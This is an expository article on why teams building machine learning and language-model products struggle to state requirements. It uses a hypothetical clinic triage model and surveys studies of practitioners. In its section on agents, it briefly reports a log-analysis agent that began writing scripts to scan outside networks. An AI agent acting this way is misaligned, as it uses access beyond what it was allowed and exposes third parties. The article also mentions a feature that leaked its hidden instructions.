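# Requirements elicitation for machine learning products: why practitioners struggle to state what their models should do

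## What a requirement is, and why a learned model makes it harder to state

Requirements elicitation is the part of software development in which a team finds out, from people, documents and trials, what a system has to do. It belongs to requirements engineering, a field that developed around software whose behaviour programmers write as explicit rules. A machine learning product gets part of its behaviour from examples instead, and its developers often cannot say in advance what the model should do, for which inputs, and how well.

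A hypothetical clinic receives about 400 messages a day through its patient website. Nurses read them in order of arrival, and last month a message about chest pain went unread until the afternoon. The clinic's manager asks a small software team for a model that flags urgent messages.

That request leaves many questions open. Chest pain is urgent, but what about a patient who will run out of insulin on Friday? Do messages from relatives count, or messages in Spanish, or a reply to an appointment reminder that also mentions the patient has stopped eating? Nobody has said how many urgent messages the model may miss, or how many false alarms the nurses will tolerate. Nobody has said whether the decision belongs to the manager who pays, the doctors who carry the clinical responsibility, or the nurses who will work from the list. If none of them decides, the programmers will, probably without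 noticing. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* lists this as a persistent problem in elicitation, in which engineers accept a vague requirement because they believe they already understand it and can fill in the gaps.

A requirement is a condition that a system must satisfy for people to accept it or find it useful, whether or not anyone has written it down. On this definition the clinic already has a requirement about insulin; what it lacks is a statement of it. (Teams in interview studies describe goals about as vague as this manager's.)

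Requirements are hard to state partly because ordinary words are ambiguous. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) noted that "sale" or "payment" means different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. In his longer example, an airline system, it is unclear whether the basic term "flight" includes a cancelled flight. Jackson advised building descriptions only from terms whose instances people can recognise reliably. "Urgent" does not meet that standard, but "a patient whom a doctor would want to treat the same day" comes closer, though two doctors may still disagree about a given patient.

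### Requirements lie in the world, specifications at the edge of the machine

Jackson placed requirements in the environment, his term for the part of the world that the machine will affect. This matters because software has access to very little of that world. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, used the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the controlling software receives no signal when a person enters. It receives signals when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. "Entries never exceed payments" is therefore a requirement but cannot serve as a specification, which is a description of a component's behaviour precise enough to judge any given output right or wrong. To get a specification, the developers have to restate the requirement in terms of coins, pushes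 and locks, using what they know about how the turnstile moves.

Jackson and Zave also asked whether the zoo's requirement is about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. The clinic must also choose how far its requirement reaches. Suppose its staff decide that a patient who needs care the same day must hear from a clinician within an hour of writing. That is a product requirement, something the whole product must do for its users. A model requirement is what the learned component must do for the product to meet that requirement, such as flagging a certain share of those patients' messages within a minute of arrival. Teams often check only the model. Echeverría, Derr and colleagues (2026), most of them at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, report that testing is still largely limited to properties such as the model's performance and omits what the surrounding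 system needs, such as throughput or robustness. A model that sorts the clinic's messages flawlessly but takes two hours to do it can't help the clinic meet its one-hour requirement.

Zave and Jackson joined these pieces in a formula in 1997:

D, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirements, S for the specification, and D for the domain assumptions, meaning what the developers assume to be true of the world regardless of what the machine does. The sign ⊢ means "entails", so R must follow from D and S alone. Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the framework with the example of a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never show green at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide.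 The requirement follows from the specification only with the added domain assumptions that drivers obey the lights and that their brakes work.

For the clinic, the parts might look like this:

- **R:** a patient who needs same-day care hears from a clinician within an hour of writing.
- **S:** when a message's text meets a certain condition, the software moves it to the top of the nurses' list within a minute.
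- **D:** patients in danger describe their symptoms, a nurse is watching the list and phones at once, and the phone number on file is correct.

Suppose a message about chest pain arrives at eleven at night. The software moves it to the top of the list, as S specifies, but nobody is there to read it. Godfrey and colleagues tell their students that when the entailment fails, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is incorrect or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the developers have assumed too little about the environment. The clinic can restrict its promise to opening hours, have the software page the doctor on call, or hire a night nurse so that the assumption "a nurse is watching the list" holds around the clock.

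A false assumption can cause a serious accident even when the requirement is sound. *Machine Learning in Production* describes the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software was required never to engage the thrust reversers in the air, but it could not directly detect whether the plane was in the air. Its designers assumed that a plane on the ground has at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, neither condition held for several seconds after landing, so the software followed its specification and blocked the reversers.

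Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that those requirements are what people need. A programmer can do much of the verification alone, but validation requires people who know the work, such as the clinic's nurses, any of whom would have asked about eleven at night. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey, finds that validation depends heavily on such knowledge.

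### What becomes of the formula when behaviour is learned

The clinic's problem so far does not depend on machine learning. The team could replace "a certain condition" with a list of words and flag any message that contains "chest", "bleeding", "faint" and so on. S would then be exact, and anyone could check a message against it. But D would have to include the assumption that every patient in danger uses a listed word, and a patient in danger who writes "it feels like someone is standing on me" would prove that false.

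So the team trains a model. Training data are the examples an algorithm uses to derive a model's behaviour. Here they are two years of messages, each with the mark a nurse gave it. A test set is a batch of examples kept out of training. The team uses it to compare the model's outputs with answers that people have judged right.

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry makes the learning data part of S for a learned component, because without them nothing describes what the component is supposed to do. D must then include the assumption that the data are true and represent the real world. Whether ordinary code implements its specification is a question of logic. The formula as a whole was always empirical, since D and R are about the world, but S was fixed. Once S contains data about the world, whether S is true becomes an empirical question too.

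| | Word list written by hand | Model learned from old messages |
|---|---|---|
| **R** | Patients who need same-day care hear from a clinician within an hour | The same |
| **S** | Flag a message that contains a listed word | Flag messages like those the nurses marked urgent; the marked messages are part of S |
| **D** | Patients in danger use a listed word; a nurse is watching | The nurses' marks were right; future messages resemble the old ones; a nurse is watching |

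The new assumptions are easy to make but hard to check. For example, the nurses may have marked fewer messages urgent on busy Mondays, or the old messages may date from before the clinic took on children. Berry cites Kästner's view that engineering the training data is itself requirements work, and that checking with the customer whether the data yield the right behaviour counts as validation. In the clinic, that would mean going through a few hundred old messages with doctors and asking whether they agree with the nurses' marks.

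Berry also proposed that the specification for a task like this should consist of measures, criteria for acceptable values of those measures, and enough about the context of use to tell what the values mean. The context is needed because the same values can be acceptable in one use and not in another. For example, a model searches 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign, and returns 400, of which 190 contain one. Its recall, the share of the correct answers that it returns, is 190/200, or 95%. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 190/400, or 47.5%. If people then weed out the wrong images before using the rest as training data, the low precision hardly matters, since they look through 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same model with the same recall and precision will cause many needless stops that surprise the drivers behind.

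The clinic resembles the first use, because a nurse reads every flagged message. The team still has to find out what happens to the unflagged messages. If the nurses read them all by evening, a message the model should have flagged waits some hours, but if the clinic means to stop reading them promptly, a patient could die as a result of a miss.

This is a useful account of what to write down, but Berry admits that the verdict on a model will rest on engineering judgement, for instance when one measure just misses its threshold and all the others pass. Such a specification also covers a model's performance over a batch of inputs, so it does not settle whether the flag on one particular message is right.

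Instead of training a model, the clinic might use a language model, which has already been trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. It can answer questions or sort messages without special training. A team directs it with a prompt, the written instructions and material that the model receives each time. Berry's analysis still applies, but the data that shaped the model's behaviour belong to its maker, and the clinic cannot go through them with its doctors. If the prompt reads "flag urgent messages", D has to include the assumption that "urgent" means the same in other people's writing as it does at the clinic.

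### Why no specification settles every input

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, illustrate the contrast with ordinary software by comparing a program that computes taxes with one that writes captions for images. A tax return is either right or wrong, and a single wrong result for a valid input is a bug, so nobody would call tax software finished because it was correct for 98% of users. For captions, there are plenty of good examples but no rule that separates good from bad, and human judges may disagree. Developers use machine learning for such tasks because they have no specification to program from.

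People may not agree on the correct output for a given input, and even where they do, they do not expect a model to be correct on every input. Kästner and colleagues remark that 30% correct answers might be a good result on a hard problem, while 99% is only okay on another. People therefore judge a model by its fit, which is how well its outputs serve a purpose, measured on examples that they hope are representative.

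Without a clear specification for each component, it is harder to find the cause of a failure. One captioning system used one model to detect objects, a second to compose sentences, and a third to pick the best sentence. It produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the second model had built an odd sentence around it, and the third had chosen that sentence anyway. In tax software, a tester would compare each component's output with its specification to find the faulty one. In the captioning system, each component did somewhat badly, but none clearly broke a rule. With another picture, correcting the detector's output by hand made the final caption worse.

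Kästner and colleagues then qualify their own contrast. Programmers almost never work from complete formal specifications. Most specifications are informal prose, many cover only part of the behaviour, and some software has no written specification. The remaining difference is that developers of ordinary software can, in principle, supply a specification when a dispute arises. The clinic can do this for some of its questions. For example, it can decide whether running out of insulin is urgent, which is an ordinary requirements question that it would also have to answer for a newly hired nurse. But nobody there can supply a rule that takes the text of any message and gives the right answer.

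Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that developers know some requirements for a learned model before they collect any data. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. Standard training does not guarantee that a model will follow such rules. Six models for labelling road scenes broke at least one of 243 logical rules in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose. In the diabetes case, for over 99% of patients, neural networks and a popular tree-based method predicted a risk that fell at some point as the time period lengthened; for two simpler methods the figure was around 20%. These figures count violations rather than harm, and the researchers think the direct consequences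 of the diabetes example are probably limited. Still, such rules are easy to state, and a program can check them on any input. The clinic could already require that a flagged message stay flagged if the patient adds "and now my left arm is numb".

Partial rules like that one leave most messages undecided, and for those the team has to say what level of performance is acceptable. *Developing AI Products Part 3*, a letter published by the education company deeplearning.ai, notes that a product manager can specify ordinary software with a drawing of its screens. For an AI product, it argues, the specification must include the conditions in which the product has to work (its operational design domain) and the performance required in each.

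### Construct, metric and criterion

"Level of performance" hides three decisions. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, a study of teams that build products on language models, separate them because people so often run them together. A construct is the quality one cares about. A metric is a number that stands for it. A criterion is the level of that number that counts as good enough. At the clinic, the construct might be that urgent messages do not slip through, the metric recall, and the criterion a recall of at least 0.95. (Not every measurement yields a number: a doctor's opinion of fifty flagged messages is a measurement too, but not a metric.)

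People can fail to state any of them. For example, the manager may have medical danger in mind while the nurses mean anything that needs an answer today. They then disagree about the construct, and measuring more precisely would not resolve the disagreement.

They may also agree on the construct but pick a metric that does not measure it. A data scientist interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) pointed out that if 10% of a dataset's entries are errors, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. Similarly, if 40 of the clinic's 400 daily messages are urgent, a model that flags nothing has 90% accuracy but zero recall.

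The criterion can be missing even when the rest of the requirement is in place, and more measurement will not produce it. Van der Maden and colleagues note that setting a threshold involves value judgments about what performance is acceptable. If the clinic receives 40 urgent messages a day, a model with a recall of 0.95 misses two of them on average. Somebody at the clinic has to decide whether missing two is tolerable, because the software team can't decide that for them.

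## What studies of working teams have found

Researchers have asked several thousand practitioners how requests like the fictional clinic manager's turn out in real companies. In a small early study in 2019, Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research, one in the car industry and one in finance, for about an hour each. Four people are too few to represent the profession, and Vogelsang and Borg called the study a first step, but the interviewees made many of the complaints that larger studies have since recorded.

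The interviewee from the car industry said that a project needs a clear evaluation metric above all, and that customers do not understand the metrics. The interviewee liked to report lift, which compares a model with random choice. Suppose a model is meant to find women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of a population, and 60% of the people it picks belong to that group. A precision of 60% may sound poor to a customer, but it is four times what picking people at random would achieve, so the model's lift is 4.

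The same interviewee had seen models perform well in development and prove useless in operation. The client had also used the training data to monitor the staff who entered it, and they had entered whatever the incentive system rewarded. Something similar could happen at the clinic if the manager judged nurses by how many messages they marked urgent.

Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making most of the decisions about metrics and data, and risked doing so without knowing enough about the business. They wanted requirements engineers to take part in those decisions.

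### Where a business goal loses detail on its way to the model team

Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, studied the same problem across 28 organisations. They interviewed 45 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 23 worked mainly on machine learning, nine on software engineering and five in management. They recruited mostly outside the largest technology companies because most organisations that have recently adopted machine learning are not technology giants.

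Of the 28 organisations, thirteen built the model first and then a product around it, thirteen started from the product, and two developed both in parallel. Few if any followed the idealised process, in which a product team finds out what clients need, works out what the model must do, and passes those requirements to a model team.

When a project starts with the model, the model team may receive only some data and the goal of predicting something accurately. One data scientist said there isn't always a specification of what data the client has or what the client wants the model to do. At the clinic, somebody would hand the programmers two years of messages and ask them to predict "urgent". The programmers would have to guess whether messages from relatives count and build that guess into the model. The product's requirements then depend on what the finished model can do. The product team,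 if there is a separate one, joins late and has little power to ask for changes. Model teams working alone also tend to overlook what the product needs beyond the model. One team's customers were fairly happy with the results but disliked how the system looked and worked.

Even when a project starts from the product and somebody has asked what the users need, the product team often fails to translate the answer into terms the model team can use. One model team never learned which inputs its model was meant for, so it could not decide which data were in scope. In another organisation, the product team chose the data and gave the model team no say. A project manager elsewhere wanted to claim that the product would have no false positives, which the data scientist knew was impossible. Model teams in this position study the whole product themselves, or they bypass the product team and talk to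 the clients.

In both orders, goals often start vague and change as clients or product teams react to the models they receive. The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer problems, plausibly because their data scientists helped negotiate the product's requirements and could reject unrealistic ones early. However, two organisations is a small sample, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

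When model teams do receive requirements, these rarely go beyond accuracy and data security. Three of the 45 participants had received a limit on the model's response time, and one had to fit the model into a fixed amount of memory. Two had received fairness requirements, meaning that the model should not treat some groups of people worse than others, while nine said fairness was not a concern for them yet.

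The source of each requirement partly explains this. Data owners and the law impose security whether or not anyone on the project thinks of it, and everybody associates accuracy with a model. Setting a limit on response time takes two pieces of knowledge that different teams usually hold. The clinic's nurses know how quickly they need the list but not that a model can be slow, and the programmers who do know this don't know how long a nurse can wait. Two participants reported that neglecting such qualities had caused trouble when their teams integrated or ran the system.

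Unrealistic expectations make the problem worse. Ten participants said they had to teach clients what machine learning can do. A product team that does not know this may promise the impossible and fail to see what data the model needs. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and was supposed to build a model from it. Nineteen participants said that the uncertainty of model development made it hard to estimate how long the work would take. Teams that ran out of time deployed models they considered poor, or postponed or cancelled the launch. Teams that deployed poor models in effect let the deadline set the minimum performance, without anyone having decided that the lower performance was acceptable.

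Model teams also pass vague requirements on to others. Some hire outside companies to label their data, which means attaching the right answer to each example. One participant had given several companies the same specification, but it was not clear enough, so their labels differed widely. Another admitted that the people who collect data are not always told what the project is for.

Nahar and Lewis sent a draft of their findings to their interviewees, and the ten who replied broadly agreed with it. However, they interviewed few managers and no clients, so their account of clients' unrealistic expectations comes from the people who could not meet those expectations.

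### What the larger counts add

Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, pooled 50 papers from 2010 to 2022 in which researchers interviewed or surveyed practitioners. The 43 papers that gave numbers reported 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, though some people may have taken part in more than one study. The team extracted 520 passages about challenges, sorted them into groups, and counted how many papers mentioned each group.

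Seventeen papers reported unrealistic expectations, which practitioners blamed on customers, managers or colleagues knowing too little about AI. Seventeen reported problem statements so vague that teams could not connect the business goal to a performance metric, and nineteen reported that models are hard to test because they lack a specification. These counts show that many research teams, working with different companies, heard the same complaints. They do not mean that a third of practitioners have each problem, because the studies covered different questions, and researchers may not have asked about a problem that their paper does not mention. The papers also include the study of 28 organisations discussed above, so the counts are not independent of that evidence.

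Practitioners in the pooled papers also frequently reported that projects start as explorations, with no clear business goal. Even when there is a goal, they find it hard to say how much a model contributes to it. The clinic's manager could count the urgent messages that nurses open within an hour, before and after the launch, but a company that wants a model to "improve sales" may never be able to separate the model's effect from everything else that affects sales.

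*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that covered who does requirements work. It drew 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. The researchers sent the link to partner companies and posted it on social media, so the sample is not random, and 72 of the 175 people who named a country worked in Brazil.

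When asked who handles requirements in their projects, 56% of respondents selected the project leader, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers. The requirements specialists Vogelsang and Borg had hoped for three years earlier were thus mostly missing, and only two respondents described themselves as requirements engineers.

Notebooks were the most common place to record requirements, used by 37% of respondents. A notebook is an interactive document in which a data scientist mixes program code, its results and comments. User stories (short statements of what a user wants to do and why) came to 36% and plain lists of requirements to 30%, while 17% said that nobody documented the requirements. Alves and colleagues report an interval of 37.1% to 37.6% for notebooks, which is far too narrow. With 171 respondents, the usual margin of error is about seven points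 either way, even if one treats the sample as random, so the lead over user stories is well within that margin. The figure for notebooks is still informative because a notebook is a tool for the person who builds the model. A nurse who wanted to check what the clinic's programmers had understood by "urgent" would have to find it among the code.

In the survey, 67% of respondents named managing customers' expectations among the most difficult activities, 57% named aligning requirements with the available data, and 34% named selecting metrics. In open-ended answers about their problems, respondents wrote most often about understanding the problem and the business, and about unclear goals. They also complained that customers and domain experts were hard to reach, and that projects set aside too little time for requirements.

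The survey and the interviews seem to disagree about explainability, the ability to say why a model gave a certain output. In the survey, 38% selected it from a list as playing a major role in their projects, whereas Nahar and Lewis found almost no requirements for it. But the survey asked what mattered, while the interviewers asked what requirements the model teams had received, and a data scientist can care a good deal about explainability without anyone having asked for it.

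Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, published the rest of the same survey. Respondents rated understanding the problem as both the most relevant and the most complex phase of a project, and reported that about 45% of their projects had reached production. It is tempting to blame unclear requirements for the other 55%. Respondents did name poor understanding of the problem as a common reason for failure, but a project that stops because an early trial shows the goal to be out of reach may have stopped for a good reason. (Asked how they found out what was required, most respondents chose answers such as interviews and prototypes. One of the answers under "others" was "wishful thinking".)

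### Teams that build on language models

A team that uses a ready-made language model often does not need a separate model team, because its own engineers write the prompt. Studies of such teams suggest that requirements still go missing even with one fewer handover, and that the gaps become apparent later, when somebody has to judge the outputs.

For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people from twelve Microsoft product teams and then surveyed the company's developers. One interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?", which the team had argued about many times. Another described a clash between researchers and engineers. The engineers were used to unit tests, small automatic checks that ordinary code must always pass, so when a benchmark showed 63 failures, they wanted to reduce the number to zero. The researcher thought the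 failures merely showed the system's limits. The two sides had no agreed criterion for judging the results, and their disagreement took the form of an argument about testing.

Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two figures from this survey. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort, but their paper gives this as the share of effort that Microsoft's teams spend on manual testing. The 36.3% appears alongside a statement that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently, but their paper gives it as the share of teams that have proper mechanisms, which reverses its meaning. Their third figure, 46.5% for choosing metrics ad hoc, is correct.

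All three findings come from a small sample. The survey went to 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories involving language models. Of the 332 who answered, 182 went on to the questions about language models, so the percentages describe, at most, those volunteers at one company.

Subject to that caution, 46.5% reported trouble finding suitable measurements for their metrics, while only 29.6% reported the lack of a specification as a challenge. Perhaps teams notice a missing requirement mainly when they try to measure something and can't. Some teams responded by treating the choice of metrics as research, bringing in linguists and other experts and testing and revising definitions of quality. Of the respondents, 57% said they had done something of this kind, and nearly all of those found it useful, but the researchers did not test whether it led to better products.

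Developers at Microsoft also get little feedback from users. Privacy rules forbid them to read customers' conversations with the product, so they depend on signals such as thumbs up and thumbs down, which few customers give. One interviewee asked how anyone could improve a product without seeing what people do with it. The clinic would get better feedback, since its nurses read every flagged message anyway and could say which flags were wrong.

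Microsoft has data scientists and testing tools that most companies lack. Van der Maden and colleagues therefore looked elsewhere and interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in organisations that ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. They identified ten practices:

| Practice | What people do | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Try the system out informally and judge by feel | 12 |
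| User feedback | Collect ratings, watch people use the product, interview them | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Consult lawyers, designers or other specialists again and again | 15 |
| Automated tests | Compute standard metrics, or have a second language model grade the outputs | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turn a word like "engaging" into something people can check | 14 |
| Selecting metrics | Pick a few numbers that people can explain or act on | 14 |
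| Building toolkits | Turn one-off checks into reusable ones | 11 |
| Alignment | Hold sessions to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting | Keep definitions, prompts and reference answers for later projects | 6 |
| Advocating | Argue inside the company for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Only the first four are evaluation in the narrow sense. The others are largely requirements work, though few of the interviewees would have called it that.

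One interviewee, who worked on case management software, held an alignment session to settle what colleagues meant by quality and found that they "were all talking about completely different things". The designers, product managers and technical staff had the user's experience in mind, while the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on groundedness, meaning whether the documents a customer has supplied support the system's answer, because the product managers could understand it and the group rejected it less than any other candidate.

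The interviewee asked the developers what they would do if the system scored 0.5 for groundedness. They did not want to answer, and the best plan anyone offered was to monitor for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The group had agreed on groundedness as a construct and had a metric for it, but had no criterion for acting on the score.

Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for situations in which a team has evaluation results but does not know what to change. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees described it. Sometimes the result is too general to act on. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, and the team accepted her verdict, but fixing the problem could have meant changing the tone, the length of the answers or the whole course of the conversation. In other cases the result is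 precise but the cause is unclear. A product may combine a prompt, a language model and a component that searches documents, each with its own settings, and a team cannot tell from a score of 4.6 out of ten which of them caused the problem.

These are different problems with the same name. A team can solve the problem in the groundedness example by deciding beforehand what it will do at a score of 0.5. But it still won't know whether the prompt or the document search caused the low score. For that, the researchers recommend the ordinary experimental practice of changing one thing at a time and measuring after each change.

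### Is informal checking a failure of practice?

Twelve of the 19 began with vibe checks, and one called them irreplaceable. Earlier researchers mostly saw such habits as a burden, or as a stopgap until better metrics were available. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these habits may be a necessary adaptation. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different days, users disagree about which output is good, and public benchmarks measure general abilities instead of the job at hand. They argue that in these conditions, a person's judgment can notice things that metrics miss.

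In one test, a voice system did something only loosely related to what the user had asked. The technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done exactly what they wanted. An automatic test written by the staff would have counted the response as a failure. In other teams, informal checks led to more systematic ones. One interviewee tried out a model by hand to learn what to look for, then generated responses with different prompts, models and settings and gave them to users in a spreadsheet to rate.

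But interviewees also described much that sounds like bad practice. One called the team's methods "not at all scientific", another said that evaluation had been too unsystematic to influence the design, and some teams launched products without evaluating them. The patronising chatbot is a problem for defenders of vibe checks, because its makers had used it themselves and noticed nothing wrong. How well an informal check works depends on the range of people who carry it out.

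Similarly, ten of the 26 interviewees in the Microsoft study were associated with reports of bugs that had reached production, including one that made a feature print its hidden instructions. Nahar and colleagues also found teams asking a language model whether generated code was syntactically correct. An ordinary program can answer that question exactly, so uncertainty doesn't justify using a language model for it.

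The argument from adaptation is convincing for early work, when a team does not yet know what to measure, but it is a much weaker reason to stop there. In the clinic, a doctor who reads fifty flagged messages and feels uneasy about some of them has learned something valuable, but unless someone turns that unease into a stated requirement, the next version of the prompt may bring the problem back without anyone noticing. Neither study compared the products of teams that made their checks systematic with those of teams that did not. The claim that informal checking is necessary is inferred from the fact that people keep doing it, but people also keep up bad habits. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their background in design and human-computer interaction influences how they read the interviews.

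### Agents, and requirements that a failure reveals

The newest study concerns AI agents, systems in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks. An agent at the clinic might read a message, look up the patient's record and book an appointment. Someone then has to decide which of these things it may do without asking, a kind of requirement that a model for flagging messages did not need.

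Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each. Twenty-two worked in Europe and the rest in Canada and the United States, and about half built agents for outside clients. The researchers used the interviews to develop a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), which has four phases. First, a team works out roughly what the client needs and which parts require an agent. It then builds the agent, mainly by writing and rewriting the prompt. Next, it judges the agent's behaviour over repeated runs. Finally, it adds the requirements it discovered through the agent's failures and repeats the cycle.

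The theory also names four tensions that push a team from one phase to the next. The first concerns the prompt, which is both a statement of what the agent should do and a part of the program. Interviewees disagreed about which it mainly is. One called writing the prompt a requirements decision, and another called it a technical tweak. In many teams the prompt replaces any separate specification, so a developer who regards a change to it as a tweak may alter what the client has asked for without telling the client.

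The second tension is between controlling an agent tightly and giving it the freedom that makes it useful. The third is between the technical team, which builds the agent, and the client, who ultimately decides whether it is good enough. These two groups still communicate at a distance. One interviewee's team never spoke to the manager directly and sent everything through an intermediary.

The fourth tension is between a fixed specification and requirements that teams discover only when the system fails. An agent for analysing computer logs took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside networks. The interviewee then proposed rewriting its prompt completely. Another team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement that the agent not sound confident without grounds. The product manager delayed the release because of this requirement, so in that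 team an evaluation result did lead to action.

Cannavale and colleagues attribute the cycle to the unpredictability of agents, which prevents a team from fixing a requirement once and verifying it once. But in one of their cases, a team with a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start, and it held. That agent presumably also ran on an unpredictable language model, so the size and clarity of the task must matter too. Interviews also cannot show which late discoveries were unavoidable. A security specialist might well have listed "do not scan other people's networks" before anyone built the log analyser. In other cases, people could not have stated the requirement earlier because their criteria change as they grade more outputs, a pattern researchers call criteria drift.

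### Four causes behind the same complaint

The complaint that requirements were unclear can have at least four causes, and each needs a different remedy. The studies provide better evidence that these causes exist than of which is most common, because nearly all the evidence is what people say about their own work. People who volunteer for an interview about evaluation probably care about it more than most. They may also describe a tidier process than the one they follow. Van der Maden and colleagues and Cannavale and colleagues both note that watching teams at work, or reading their prompts and tests, might give a different picture. Self-reports are least reliable about who is to blame, and most respondents were people who build the systems.

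For that reason, the first cause, **little knowledge of machine learning among those who request models**, should be treated with caution. It leads to requests such as a model without false positives, and to customers who will pay for programming but not for data or later improvements. Studies repeatedly report this problem, but the reports come from data scientists describing absent customers. Two of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees suggested training sessions for clients. At the clinic, an hour explaining what a recall of 0.95 means would probably help the manager, but the programmers would learn nothing about insulin from it.

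The programmers know little about the domain they build for. Respondents to the survey by Alves and colleagues admitted this about themselves, which makes it more credible than a complaint about others. One data scientist in the study of 28 organisations wished for a week or two with a single person who understood the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". To fix this, the programmers need time with people who know the work, not better training in machine learning. Those people are often busy or sit in another department.

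The third cause is **uncertainty about what is achievable**, which affects experts as much as beginners. Even if the clinic had a manager trained in statistics and a programmer who used to be a nurse, they could not say in advance whether two years of messages are enough to reach a recall of 0.95. The remedy is a trial, and some of the people Nahar and Lewis interviewed set aside a fixed period for experiments at the start of a project for this reason. Until the trial is over, it may be more honest to keep a requirement vague, because any firm number would be a guess.

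The last cause is **weak incentives**. In eight of the 50 papers that Nahar and colleagues pooled for their meta-summary, practitioners reported that a lack of incentives, resources or education kept them from achieving qualities such as fairness, security and safety, and some teams waited for customers to complain about unfair results. More knowledge helps little here, because people may already know what is missing but have no reason to supply it. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that early in a project, evaluation with users mattered only insofar as it helped the project win funding inside the company. Another said that when problems are found shortly before a launch, everyone agrees to release the product and deal with them later, but nobody ever pays for the repair.

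## Why requirements often appear only after people see outputs

Even if everyone at the clinic had the knowledge and the incentive to get the requirements right, the doctors might be unable to say in advance which messages they want flagged.

If a team building a model to flag patient messages asks a clinic staff member which ones it should flag, she may answer "anything that needs care the same day". The programmers then show her fifty messages with a trial model's decision on each. The model left a message about a mild headache unflagged, which is correct by her rule. Then she notices that the same patient has written about the headache three times this week, and she wants the message flagged after all. She had not thought of such a case before. People need some criteria to start judging outputs, but they have to see and judge real examples to work out everything they want.

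Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) described this circle in *Who Validates the Validators?* and coined the term "criteria drift". Their "criteria" include both the qualities a person checks for and the level that counts as good enough. They noticed the drift while testing EvalGen, a tool they had built for a different problem. Teams that use language models often produce more outputs than anyone can read, so they write automatic checks. Some checks are ordinary code, such as a word counter. Others are prompts that have a second language model judge the outputs. The second model also makes mistakes, so someone has to verify the checks.

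In EvalGen, a person grades a small number of outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Meanwhile, the tool generates several versions of each check and keeps the one that best matches the grades. It reports coverage, which is the share of outputs graded bad that the checks also reject, and the false failure rate, which is the share of outputs graded good that the checks reject.

In a first test without outside users, the researchers compared EvalGen with an older tool that chose its own criteria from the prompt. On 100 product descriptions, the older tool wrote nine checks that caught 49% of the bad outputs. EvalGen, using criteria the researchers had picked, caught 73% with four checks. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, both tools caught a third of the bad outputs, but the older one also added a check for neutral tone that the researchers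 did not want. The researchers had also graded the outputs themselves, which put them in an unusually good position to pick criteria.

### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

For their user study, Shankar and colleagues advertised on Twitter and took the first nine people who had built language model software for a company or product. Participants had up to 40 minutes to check a model's work on 100 tweets, and they thought aloud as they worked. The prompt's instructions were to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, return a bulleted list, and not extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change the prompt, and three did.

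The participants began by reviewing the table of outputs. Six then let EvalGen suggest criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded five to ten outputs first. Most deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. They then graded more outputs, with some people grading for up to ten minutes, looked at how well the checks agreed with their grades, and ran the checks on all 100 outputs. Three then went back to revise.

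Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the suggested criteria, but five still changed their minds as they graded, wanting to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output. One of the two who had graded first said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Another, who had started from the suggestions, regretted it and thought the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first.

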